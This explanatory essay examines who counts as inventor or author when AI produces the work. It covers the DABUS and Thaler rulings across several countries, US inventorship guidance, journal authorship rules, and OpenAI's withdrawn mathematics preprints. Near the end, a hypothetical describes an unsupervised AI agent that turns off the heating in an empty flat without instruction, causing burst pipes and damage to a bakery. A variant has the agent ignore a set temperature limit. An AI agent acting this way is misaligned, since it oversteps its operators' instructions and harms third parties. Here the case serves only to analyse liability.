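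The office borrowed this standard from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about when a colleague counts as a joint inventor. Under *Pannu*, each joint inventor must:

- contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice
- make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention
- do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors

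In effect, the 2024 guidance had examiners treat the person and the AI system much like joint inventors and ask whether the person had contributed enough to qualify as an inventor.

On 28 November 2025 the USPTO's new director, John Squires, withdrew the office's earlier guidance in full. In its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the office reasoned that joint inventorship is a relationship between people. An AI system is not a person, so when one human works with AI there is no joint inventorship to assess. The office asks only whether that human conceived the invention, under the same standard as for any other invention. The *Pannu* test now applies only to deciding which of several humans are inventors.

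The office now treats AI systems as tools of the human inventor, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases, even though they may "generate ideas". Examiners generally presume that the named inventors are correct, but they should reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. A priority claim gives a later application the benefit of an earlier filing date. The office will not accept one based on a foreign application, such as a DABUS application, that names an AI system as the sole inventor.

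Rich and Borella (2025) argue on the blog Patent Docs that the revision changed the emphasis but not the law. Both versions rest on the same Federal Circuit decisions, but the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents. They compare this to sports officials enforcing the same rules differently.

That is probably right in practice, but on paper the new test looks harder for somebody working alone with an AI system. Under the 2024 guidance, a researcher who contributed significantly to a claim could be its inventor even if the system had supplied the rest. Under the 2025 guidance, the researcher must have had every element of the claim clearly in mind. The presumption in favour of the named inventor makes the test easier to pass, because an examiner will seldom have a reason to investigate.

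Calling an AI system a tool also doesn't establish that its user conceived anything. The office describes AI systems as tools used by "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", so it assumes that a human conceived the invention. Thaler says that no human conceived the inventions he attributes to DABUS.

### What the inventor signs

*Title 35* of the U.S. Code, which contains the Patent Act, requires each inventor to sign an oath or declaration that he or she made or authorised the application and believes himself or herself to be an original inventor of something it claims. The document must also acknowledge that a wilful false statement is punishable by a fine, up to five years in prison, or both.

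So an American inventor is answerable for these statements and can go to prison for lying in them. But the second statement concerns the inventor's belief, so an honest mistake about who had the idea is not a crime. Anyone who has made such a statement can also correct it later.

The inventor doesn't always have to sign, either. The applicant, often a company, may file a substitute statement if the inventor has died, lacks legal capacity, cannot be found after a diligent search, or refuses to sign despite having a duty to hand over the invention. A patent can therefore name as its inventor a dead person, who can't explain, correct or pay for anything. This is sensible if the purpose of naming an inventor is to record accurately who had the idea, but it would be strange if the purpose were to have a person available when the invention goes wrong.

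### One molecule, two prompts

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system to design a drug molecule that blocks a certain protein and is safe to swallow. The system returns a complete structure. A laboratory makes the compound, and it works.

A second chemist has studied the protein and worked out that a particular ring of atoms, with fluorine at one position and a certain side chain at another, should fit it. The chemist describes the compound to the same system and asks it to draw the compound and check that it would be stable. The system returns the same structure.

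The second chemist can truthfully sign the declaration because he or she conceived the whole molecule before the system produced anything, and used the system as a laboratory instrument.

The first chemist may not qualify as the inventor, because the prompt contained a goal but no solution. Nobody else seems a better candidate. The system's developers built a general tool and never thought of this molecule, and neither the chemist's employer nor the AI system is an individual, as an inventor must be. If nobody conceived the molecule, nobody can truthfully sign as its inventor, so, as with DABUS, there is no patent and anyone may use the idea.

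Conception means forming the idea, so someone who hears about a finished invention from a colleague doesn't become its inventor by understanding it. Similarly, for a patent on a new plant, the USPTO requires the inventor to have helped create the plant as well as noticed that it was unique. The first chemist could reply that, after reading the output, he or she knew every atom of the molecule and could describe it precisely. Knowledge of every element of the claim does count under the office's test. The chemist could also argue that if an AI system is like a microscope, the person looking through it makes the discovery. This side of the argument seems weaker, but it isn't hopeless, because the Federal Circuit left open the question of AI-assisted inventions in Thaler's case.

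Some cases fall in between. Suppose the first chemist sees that the molecule would damage the liver and replaces one group of atoms to prevent this. Under the 2024 guidance, that change might well have counted as a significant contribution to a claim on the altered molecule. Under the 2025 guidance, the chemist must have had a definite idea of the whole altered molecule, most of which came from the machine. The chemist probably meets this test, because inventors may build on ideas they get from elsewhere.

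### When the name is wrong

If the first chemist signs anyway, the patent office will probably accept the signature, much as the British office accepts a name without checking it. But if the patent's owner sues an American competitor, the competitor can argue that the patent is invalid because it names the wrong inventors, and it has good reason to look for evidence. A British competitor with no claim of its own to the patent can't make that argument.

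That is what happened in the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2026). In 2013 the owner of Fortress, a railing company, had the idea for a cable railing sold as a preassembled panel. An employee sketched it, but in the prototype the cables rotated as they were tightened. Two people at a Chinese quality-control company, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested fixes, which Fortress used in the final design. Fortress then obtained two patents that named only its owner and its employee as inventors.

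In 2021 Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, which discovered during the litigation what Lin and Huang had contributed. Fortress acknowledged that both were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him to the patents, but Huang had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact details. A court can correct the inventors named on a patent only after notice to "all parties concerned" and a hearing, and Judge Lourie held that an omitted co-inventor is such a party. Since Fortress could not notify Huang, the court could not correct the patents. A patent that names the wrong inventors is invalid if it cannot be corrected. The ruling did not depend on any intention to deceive.

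In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed that May, Fortress Iron argued that Huang had no remaining stake in the patents, because under Chinese law his rights belonged to his employer, which had transferred them to Fortress. It warned that the ruling gives every co-inventor a "kill switch", because an inventor who moves to a competitor could destroy the patent by objecting to being named. Fortress also reported that it had found Huang after the ruling and had asked the patent office to add him. The office had not done so when Fortress filed the petition, but the patents may still survive.

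The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning could be a problem for the first chemist. Fortress had a missing human inventor to look for, but if the only named inventor did not conceive the molecule and no other human did, no one can correctly be named on the patent. By the court's reasoning, it should then be invalid. According to IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026), no court since *Fortress Iron* has considered how its notice requirement applies when a patent names someone who is not an inventor.

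Deliberate errors in naming inventors carry a heavier penalty than honest ones. IPWatchdog describes a November 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Massachusetts found that Inline Plastics had intentionally left two outside consultants off its patents for tamper-resistant food containers. Drawings that the consultants' firm made in October 2002 already showed the tear strip, and the court gave them more weight than the named inventors' later testimony. It inferred an intent to deceive and made the whole family of patents unenforceable, including those that were not part of the lawsuit. Correcting the names afterwards does not cure this kind of misconduct. In a dispute over the first chemist's molecule, the record of prompts might serve as the same kind of evidence as those drawings.

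American law, unlike the British system, gives someone both the power and a reason to check who is named as inventor. But this works only for patents that end up in court. A reader commenting on the IPWatchdog article pointed out that owners enforce only a small percentage of patents, and that a defendant usually has to obtain the owner's internal documents to learn of the defect, so the first chemist might well never be caught.

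### Answering for a claim and answering for harm

Suppose the molecule becomes a medicine that injures patients. Like the British provisions, the American provisions on the oath and on correcting inventors don't make the named inventor liable for those injuries. A patient who proved that the patent named the wrong chemist might get the patent invalidated, but would receive no compensation. Invalidation would mainly benefit other manufacturers, who could then sell the same drug.

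The patients would probably sue the manufacturer instead, and that claim would not depend on which of the two prompts produced the molecule. Even if no human conceived the molecule, so that no one could truthfully sign as its inventor, a company still made and sold it, so there need not be a liability gap. Properly naming an inventor also does not guarantee that anyone will have to pay damages.

The penalties for a wrong name also fall on different parties. A person who lies in the declaration risks prosecution, while the owner, often a company that invented nothing, loses the patent. A court invalidated Fortress's patents because of Huang's absence, but Huang faced no penalty.

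### Authors, and companies that count as authors

Thaler also brought a parallel case in copyright. In 2019 he applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing a "Creativity Machine" as its author and himself as the owner. He had also described DABUS to the patent office as a "Creativity Machine", and *The Final Word?* (Schneider, 2026) identifies the picture's listed author as DABUS. The Copyright Office refused the application because no human had created the work.

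The Copyright Act does not define "author", so in the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) Judge Millett inferred its meaning from the rest of the statute. Copyright belongs to the author from creation, which assumes that authors can own property. It generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and a transfer of ownership requires a signature. Joint authors must intend to combine their work. The Act mentions machines only as things that people own, use and repair.

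None of these features is essential by itself. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women were authors even though the law forbade them to own their copyrights. These examples are a reason for caution about the British reasoning, which relied heavily on DABUS's inability to hold rights. The D.C. Circuit instead concluded from the Act as a whole that an author must be a human being.

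Thaler reasonably objected that companies and governments already count as authors. When an employee creates something as part of the job, the employer is "considered the author" and owns the copyright. Judge Millett stressed that Congress wrote that the employer is "considered" the author, rather than that it *is* the author. A human creates the work, and the law then immediately transfers the author's position to the employer. Thaler's argument that the Creativity Machine was his employee failed because there was no human author whose position could pass to him.

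The court did not decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author, because he raised that argument too late. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. The judges stressed that people can copyright work they make with AI, as long as the author is human, but left open how much that person has to contribute. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

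Patent and copyright law both require a human creator, but they treat that person differently when a company owns the result. An employee who invents something remains the named inventor even if the employer owns the patent, but when an employee writes a manual for the same company, the law treats the company as the author. The law can therefore require that a human create something and also that only a firm's name appear on it.

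## Other countries: naming the human behind the machine, or accepting the machine

Thaler lost in Britain and the United States because he maintained that no human had invented the container or the beacon, and the courts accepted his claim. Judges in Germany and Switzerland were less willing to do so, and held that Thaler could name himself as the inventor even though he said DABUS had done the work. India's Copyright Office took a similar approach to a picture. A judge in Australia and the patent office in South Africa instead accepted the machine as the inventor.

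The German, Swiss and Indian decisions each contain some test for connecting a human with an AI system's output. If one of those tests worked well, a legislator could borrow it to decide who answers for what an AI agent does.

### Germany: "caused" but not "created"

Thaler applied for a German patent on the container in October 2019. When the patent office refused to accept DABUS as the inventor, he offered the Federal Patent Court four versions, in order of preference:

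- DABUS as the inventor, "c/o Stephen L. Thaler, PhD"
- no inventor at all
- Thaler as the inventor, with a sentence in the patent's description stating that an AI system called DABUS had created the invention
- Thaler as the inventor, with a note on the form stating that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention

The court accepted only the version with "caused". Thaler and the head of the patent office both appealed. In *DABUS* (2024), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed both appeals on 11 June.

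The judges agreed with the British courts that an inventor must be a natural person, and for much the same reasons. They also pointed to a 1936 change in German law. Until then, the right to a patent had belonged to the applicant, and the courts had developed special doctrines for inventions made within businesses. Those doctrines lost their basis when the right passed to the inventor, so a German company can't be an inventor either.

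But the Federal Court of Justice set a low standard for who counts as the inventor. A contribution that significantly influenced the overall result is enough, even if it is not inventive in itself. The court excludes contributions that made no difference to the solution and work done on another person's instructions. This is much more lenient than the American requirement that the inventor form a definite idea of the whole invention. The chemist who asked an AI system for a drug molecule and supplied only a goal might well qualify in Germany.

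It is unclear which human contributions are sufficient, because the judges declined to say. They listed several that commentators have proposed, including making or owning the system, training it in a special way, starting the search that led to the invention, and choosing among the results. They didn't have to pick one, because they thought some human contribution could always be found. They wrote that, as far as science currently knows, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence.

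The publications they cited for this date from 2019 to 2023, and AI systems have become far more autonomous since. The statement probably still holds, but only because it is weak enough that training a system counts as preparation, and somebody trained every such system. But as systems do more by themselves, that preparation has less to do with any particular result.

A 1966 German ruling stated that an invention is inconceivable without an inventor. The Federal Court of Justice read this to mean only that the original rights in an invention arise in the people who contributed to it and not in an organisation. On that reading, the ruling does not address who answers for an invention's consequences, so it offers little support for the claim that a human being must stand behind anything an AI system invents.

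The court accepted the statement that Thaler "caused" DABUS to generate the invention but rejected the statement that DABUS "created" it, although both versions named Thaler and disclosed DABUS's role. The judges reasoned that the naming of an inventor must be unambiguous and consistent. If the papers name Thaler but add that DABUS created the invention, a reader can't tell whether DABUS was a tool or whether Thaler is denying that he was the inventor. If they state that Thaler caused DABUS to generate the invention, then Thaler is the one who acted and DABUS is the means he used. The note about DABUS then has no legal effect, and the office can ignore it when it records the inventor's name. The "created" version also had a procedural problem, because Thaler wanted to put that sentence in the patent's description, which he could not freely amend at that stage.

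The two sentences can describe the same events. If Thaler switched DABUS on, left the room, and came back to find a description of a container, he would have caused DABUS to generate the invention, and in an everyday sense DABUS would also have created it. So in accepting wording that was consistent with his being the inventor, the court did not establish that he had done more than he admitted in Britain. His later attempt to name himself there failed because the attached papers contradicted the form.

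Whether the words were correct was a separate matter. Applicants must tell the truth about inventorship, but, as in Britain, the office normally leaves it to rival inventors to challenge an applicant's statement.

### The European Patent Office: the same sentence on a different form

The European Patent Office (EPO) examines applications under a treaty, the European Patent Convention. In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), an EPO Board of Appeal ruled against Thaler, holding that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. Like the British courts, the board relied on the ordinary meaning of "inventor" and on the rights that an inventor receives.

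The board also said that applicants have to name an inventor mainly to protect the inventor's rights, to help with compensation claims under national law, and to identify the legal basis of the applicant's claim to the patent. This compensation is presumably what an employer may owe an employee for a valuable invention, rather than damages for someone the invention injures. Thaler argued that the public has a right to know how an invention came about. The board disagreed, partly because inventors can ask the EPO not to publish their names.

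As a fallback, Thaler had asked to proceed without naming an inventor. The EPO Boards of Appeal accepted that the duty to name one arguably doesn't apply if no human inventor exists. But an applicant who is not the inventor must still derive the right to the patent from one, as in Britain, and owning a machine does not meet that requirement.

The board admitted that, as a result, an AI-generated invention might meet every test of patentability while nobody had the right to patent it. It thought legislators should decide whether this was a real problem. It also doubted that applicants like Thaler were being treated unfairly, because it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor.

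Thaler followed that suggestion in a divisional application and lost again in February 2026. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25* (2026), a different board agreed that an applicant can name a human as the inventor of something developed with AI, because such work always involves some human input. He lost because the form named him as the inventor, but an addendum much like the British one stated that DABUS had conceived the invention independently.

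A milder addendum stated that Thaler had "caused" DABUS "to conceive of" the invention, and that DABUS had identified what was new and important about it. The board called identifying this the core work of an inventor, so this addendum also contradicted the form.

Thaler believed he was using the wording that had succeeded in Germany. The board doubted this, and its doubt seems justified. The German original of the judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof's *DABUS* (2024), uses *generieren*, "to generate", for the machine's part. "Conceive" is a stronger word, and American courts use it for what makes someone an inventor.

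Thaler had therefore also submitted the German sentence itself, in German. The EPO Boards of Appeal also rejected that version, because of the form he had used. The EPO's form is for applicants who are not the inventor, or not the only one. The German form also covers applicants who are the sole inventor, and Thaler had expressly stated on it that the applicant was the inventor. On the EPO's form, the same sentence left it unclear whether DABUS was supposed to be a second inventor.

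Less than four weeks before the hearing, Thaler finally named himself as the inventor without qualification. The board refused to consider this because he could have done it much earlier. The chairman of the examining division had twice invited him to file a new request at the previous stage, and he had declined. He may get another chance, since Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026) reports that he has already filed a further divisional application.

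Just Patent Law also noticed that the board required a "legally capable person", not a human being. The blog suggests that if a country one day gave AI agents some rights, the European rule might allow them to be named as inventors. This seems unlikely, because the rules also require the inventor's family name and given names. But the blog is right that the objection to DABUS concerned its legal status, which legislators can change, and not its abilities.

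### Switzerland: data, training and recognition

The German court considered only whether Thaler's form was acceptable. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) went further in *B-2532/2024*, deciding on 26 June 2025 that Thaler's actions made him the inventor.

He had first asked the Swiss patent office to name DABUS or, failing that, nobody, and the court rejected both requests. Swiss rules require the inventor's first name, surname and place of residence, which only a human being has. The 1954 legislation introduced the duty to name an inventor to protect the "inventor's honour", in response to a demand that mattered especially to employed inventors. The judges accepted that an AI system has no honour to protect, but thought that the people who work with it may well deserve credit.

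Thaler's remaining request was to be named as inventor himself because he owned the software. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht reviewed scholars' views on who invents when an AI system does much of the work. Some favour the person who combines the data and designs the collection method. Others favour the user who gives the system a problem to solve. Most favour the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. The judges found the majority view understandable, because patent law is concerned with the result rather than how someone reached it, and people can patent things they discover by accident. They were not persuaded that the system's economic owner should count as the inventor, since paying for research doesn't make anyone an inventor.

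Nobody disputed that Thaler had supplied data, trained DABUS and sent the invention to his patent attorneys. He said he had given the system no problem to work on. The patent office replied that this was technically impossible, but it didn't explain what else a human must have contributed. The court did not resolve the disagreement. It relied on Thaler's statement that DABUS had turned its chains of ideas into ordinary language, which he then gave to his attorneys. From this it concluded that he had received finished solutions and had himself recognised that they were a protectable invention. It held that his contributions, taken together, were enough to make him the inventor.

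The evidence for the conclusion about recognition is rather thin. Thaler has told other authorities that DABUS itself identified what was new, and people can forward a document to a lawyer without forming an opinion of it. But somebody had to decide that this output was worth taking to a patent attorney, and Thaler has never named anyone else who did.

According to the Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognising the outcome as a patentable invention and applying for protection. In the judgment itself, the court is more cautious and largely leaves open which contribution would be enough on its own.

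Thaler's victory was modest. The court ordered the office to resume examining the application with him as the inventor, but it did not grant a patent. Because he had obtained only his third choice, the court considered him one-sixth successful and ordered him to pay five-sixths of the costs.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht also acknowledged a limit to its approach, which is that a human contribution becomes harder to identify as AI systems become more autonomous and people influence them less. Thaler's case was easy in this respect because one man had built, trained and owned the machine and then read its output.

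### India: the person who causes the work

Unlike the patent courts, India's Copyright Office already had a statutory rule for computer-generated works. The Copyright Act 1957 defines the author of such a work as "the person who causes the work to be created".

Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture at issue in his American copyright case, with DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. The office rejected the application in August 2026. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, accepted that an AI-generated work can be original enough for copyright. But he held that DABUS could not be the author because it is neither a natural person nor a "juristic" one (a legal person that is not a human being).

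Thaler argued that DABUS had produced the final image without a text prompt or human intervention. The Registrar replied that Thaler had designed DABUS's architecture, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs, including the training photographs, which he had taken himself. The Registrar wrote, "Autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work", and concluded that Thaler was the person who had caused the picture to be created.

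He also rejected the comparison with companies and Hindu idols, which Indian law can treat as persons, because no statute gives DABUS that status. His wording seems to imply that a company, unlike DABUS, could be the person who causes a work. If so, the Indian rule differs from German and Swiss patent law, under which only a human can be named as the inventor.

The office was willing to accept Thaler as the author, but he would not amend the application unconditionally. It therefore rejected the application, leaving him free to seek a remedy with corrected details. He appealed instead. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice on the appeal on 26 November 2026. The notice asks for a response to the appeal and does not indicate how the court will rule. The next hearing is in March 2027.

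### Australia and South Africa: the machine as inventor

For about nine months, Australian law allowed a machine to be an inventor. The Deputy Commissioner of Patents had treated Thaler's application as lapsed because it named DABUS as the inventor. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set that decision aside on 30 July 2021 in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*.

Beach first argued that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whoever or whatever does something, so it can refer to a thing, just as "computer" and "printer" can refer to a person or a machine. "We are both created and create," he wrote. "Why cannot our own creations also create?" The Australian Act does not define "inventor", and Beach saw nothing in the Act that excluded machines. He thought it wrong to add a restriction that Parliament had not clearly made, or to rely on dictionaries compiled before machines could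 do such work.

The Deputy Commissioner had argued that, if the inventor were a machine, the office would have no person to grant the patent to. Beach replied that this confuses inventing with owning. Only a human being or another legal person can own a patent, but it doesn't follow that only a human being can invent. He also disliked that, under the official view, a new, useful and inventive product could be unpatentable merely because the applicant could not fill in the inventor's name on the form.

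This is the clearest statement by any judge of the case for Thaler, and it is a strong answer to the argument that DABUS cannot be an inventor because it cannot hold rights. But someone then has to explain how the right to the patent reaches the applicant. The blog IPwars (2021) described Beach's ruling as deciding that an AI system can be an inventor, "or at least" that someone who derives title from one can be entitled to the patent. British judges rejected that kind of derivation when they rejected the comparison with a cow and its calf.

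DABUS would have owned nothing even under this ruling. Beach noted that Thaler held the copyright in its source code and owned, operated and was responsible for the computer that ran it. He also doubted Thaler's description of DABUS as autonomous and would have called it only semi-autonomous.

Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed the ruling on 13 April 2022 in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler*. The decision, which Mondaq reported was unanimous, brought Australia into line with most other countries in requiring the inventor to be a natural person. As in Britain, nobody had tested the claim that DABUS did the inventing, because both parties had agreed that the invention was the output of its processes. The High Court of Australia declined to hear a further appeal in November 2022, which Managing IP's *Australia’s top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* described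 as the end of the road for the application.

South Africa had granted Thaler a patent shortly before Beach's ruling. According to CommBar Matters' *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents*, it was his only success at that point. The patent names DABUS as the inventor, but South Africa's patent office checks only the formalities of an application, not whether the invention is new or inventive. No court had to interpret the word "inventor" before the grant either, so the patent is weak evidence that South African law accepts machine inventors. Thaler owns the patent, so a human holds the rights in South Africa too.

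### Other rulings

Elsewhere Thaler has mostly lost for the same reason as in Britain, that an inventor must be a natural person. The EPO Boards of Appeal listed the rulings from New Zealand and South Korea, and the Bundesverwaltungsgericht listed the one from Taiwan. The dispute continues in Canada. GreyB's *Appeal Filed* (2025) reported in December that Thaler had gone to the Federal Court to argue that the meaning of "inventor" should evolve. He wants the court to declare that DABUS qualifies and that he owns the resulting rights.

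| Country | Body and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, August 2021 | Upheld the refusal |
| New Zealand | High Court, March 2023 | Upheld the refusal |
| South Korea | Seoul High Court, May 2024 | Upheld the refusal |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025 | Upheld the refusal |
| Canada | Patent Appeal Board | Refused the application; Thaler appealed to the Federal Court |

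### Who caused the agent to act?

The Indian answer comes closest of these to identifying an answerable party. It depends on who caused something to happen, whereas the patent courts ask who had or contributed to an idea, and it seems to allow that party to be a firm. But all the rulings concerned a man who had built, trained, owned and run the machine. Commercial AI agents seldom have one person in all those roles.

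Suppose a company that manages flats builds an agent on another firm's AI model and uses it to cut heating costs. An employee connects the agent to the controls of one building and tells it to reduce the bill by a fifth. The agent is running unsupervised during a cold week when it turns off the heating in an empty flat, which nobody told it to do. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the stock of the bakery below.

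Applying the German test would mean finding a human being who significantly influenced the result. The employee is one candidate, and the engineers who trained the model are others. If the employee was only passing on a manager's instructions, the exclusion for instructed work might make the manager the candidate instead. Neither firm could be named, since an organisation cannot be an inventor. The baker would therefore get the name of a person who probably can't afford to replace the stock. It makes sense to credit only human beings, because only they can have had the idea, but it would be strange to make only human beings liable for compensation.

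The Swiss test runs into a different difficulty, because nobody recognised the output. The model's developer supplied most of the data and did the training, and the property company set the task, but the agent turned off the heating before anyone saw its decision. Most Swiss scholars consider recognising the output the decisive contribution. With an invention, a person is always involved at the end, because it sits in a file until someone reads it and takes it to a patent attorney, whereas an agent's action can do damage without anyone reviewing it first. If the agent had to ask for approval before changing the heating, whoever approved the change would make the decisive contribution and be a natural person to hold to account.

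Under the Indian rule, the property company seems to have caused the agent to act, because it chose the goal, gave the agent access to the controls and set it running. However, the Registrar relied on the fact that Thaler had designed the system, decided how to train it and provided its inputs, not on his having pressed a button. By those standards, the model's developer has at least as good a claim to be the cause. The Registrar did not have to choose between the developer and the user, because Thaler was both.

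One attraction of Beach's approach is that the record could state that the machine did something, while the law separately picks a person to hold the rights. A legislature could treat duties the same way. The agent's log would show that it turned off the heating, and a statute would specify which firm pays the baker, so neither firm would have to pretend that a human made the decision. But owning and operating the machine, which connected Thaler with DABUS, would not settle which firm should pay, because the developer owns the model and the property company operates the agent.

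Small changes to the story affect which firm seems responsible. If the property company had told the agent never to let a flat fall below 12 degrees, and the agent ignored the limit, most people would hold the developer responsible. If the company had forgotten to set a limit, they would hold the company responsible. Yet both firms helped cause the flood in either version. The two versions differ in which firm made a mistake, or which could most easily have prevented the damage, and the word "caused" doesn't express either difference. The law could also make both firms liable and let the baker sue either, much as a patent can name several inventors, but legislators or judges would have to decide to do that.

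The German case also suggests how the firms would argue. "The company caused the agent to turn off the heating" and "the agent turned off the heating" are both true, and the company's lawyers would prefer the second. The German court was deciding whose name to put on a patent form, so it could rely on the choice of words and leave the facts to anyone who wanted to dispute them. The baker's claim would depend on the facts, including what the employee asked for, what the agent had access to and what the developer knew about how its model behaves.

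## Scientific papers: AI barred from authorship because it cannot answer for errors

Courts required a human inventor because of the wording of the patent statutes and because the right to a patent has to start with someone who can hold it. Scientific journals refuse to list AI systems as authors because an author has to answer for the paper, which an AI system can't do. Unlike the courts' reasons, this one supports the wider argument that a person should be answerable for AI outputs.

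### The rule and its reason

Most journals take their authorship rules from one of two bodies. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors and publishers in all fields. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who meets four criteria:

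- contributing substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity

According to ICMJE, chatbots cannot be authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Humans are therefore responsible for anything they submit that AI helped to produce. The committee kept this position when it updated its recommendations in January 2026 and added a separate section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026). In it, ICMJE tells authors not to list or cite an AI system as an author and asks them to disclose which tool they used and why.

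In its February 2023 position statement, COPE gives the same reason, that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Most publishers follow COPE on this, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). The American Mathematical Society records in *Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it adopted the statement.

COPE's second reason is that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. This resembles the British ruling that DABUS could not hold an inventor's rights. This second reason would no longer apply if a legislature gave AI systems legal personality, but the first might. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, treats the first reason as a moral point, arguing that even systems that do research independently don't qualify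 as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions.

American patent law can credit people for a discovery even if they won't or can't answer for it. A patent can name an inventor who has died or who refuses to sign the declaration. Under ICMJE's criteria, by contrast, a scientist who had the crucial idea for a paper but won't be accountable for it is not an author and belongs in the acknowledgements.

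### What an author has to do

Suppose a reader notices that the two groups in a drug trial add up to more patients than the researchers recruited, and writes to the journal. The editor contacts the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal. ICMJE expects this person to respond to critiques after publication and to cooperate if the journal asks for data. If the mistake was a typo, the authors publish a correction. If it undermines the result, they or the journal retract the paper. A researcher who made up patients may face an investigation by their university and could lose a grant or a job.

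An AI system could find the slip, explain it and draft the correction, probably faster than the author. But it has no duty to do so, somebody has to run it, and no university can dismiss it. So the claim that AI can't take responsibility is mostly about duties and consequences, and it doesn't become false as the systems get better at research.

These duties are also limited. An author who makes an honest mistake faces a correction and some embarrassment, and the authorship criteria do not entitle an injured patient to compensation.

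Journals don't check authors' names much more than patent offices check inventors' names. ICMJE leaves it to the authors to decide who qualifies, and sends disputes to the institution where they did the work. A scientist who let an AI system write a whole paper without disclosing it would probably get it past the editor, much as a patent applicant would get past the British office. But the journal can retract the paper later. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE advises retraction if journals can't verify who wrote a paper, if there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research", or if the authors concealed the involvement of AI. Publishers are still revising their rules. The PLOS Medicine Staff Editors (2026), in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, explained new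 policies on use and disclosure on 2 December.

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects COPE's reasoning. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), he accepts that AI systems can't be answerable for papers, but argues that authors don't have to be. His argument has some merit, since specialists on a large project usually can't vouch for each other's work, such as the genetics or the statistics. ICMJE deals with this by asking each author to know who is responsible for the other parts and to make sure that someone resolves any problem.

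If the aim is for someone to deal with errors, one answerable author per paper would be enough, and journals could list an AI system alongside a human who answers for everything. Keeping AI off the byline altogether requires the stronger premise that *every* author must be answerable. ICMJE adopts that premise because it wants credit and accountability to go together. That policy is reasonable, but the need for an answerable person doesn't require it.

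### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), adds that OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix.

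So a firm answered for the error. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists OpenAI as its author and names no mathematician who vouches for any of the results. The company had also listed only "OpenAI" as author on its technical paper in May, when its model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. When the Computational Complexity blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company deserved the credit.

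When OpenAI released another ten results in August, it argued in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship of proofs generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how they came about. It added that "we take responsibility for their correctness". OpenAI thus separates credit from responsibility, which ICMJE joins, by crediting the machine with the argument and answering for it itself.

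American copyright law can treat a company as an author, but ICMJE would not accept a company's name alone. It lets a group put its name on a paper only if the group identifies the members who can take credit and responsibility. It isn't obvious that a named individual would have answered for the papers better than OpenAI, which withdrew them in less than a day. One mathematician could hardly have answered for 722 manuscripts across several fields.

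An individual can offer understanding. A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study, published recommendations informed by more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and "take full responsibility for the content". If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody understands it, the duty shifts to the lab, which must ensure that people come to understand the proof and must help pay for that work. AGMAI would prefer labs not to test advanced problems on unreleased models.

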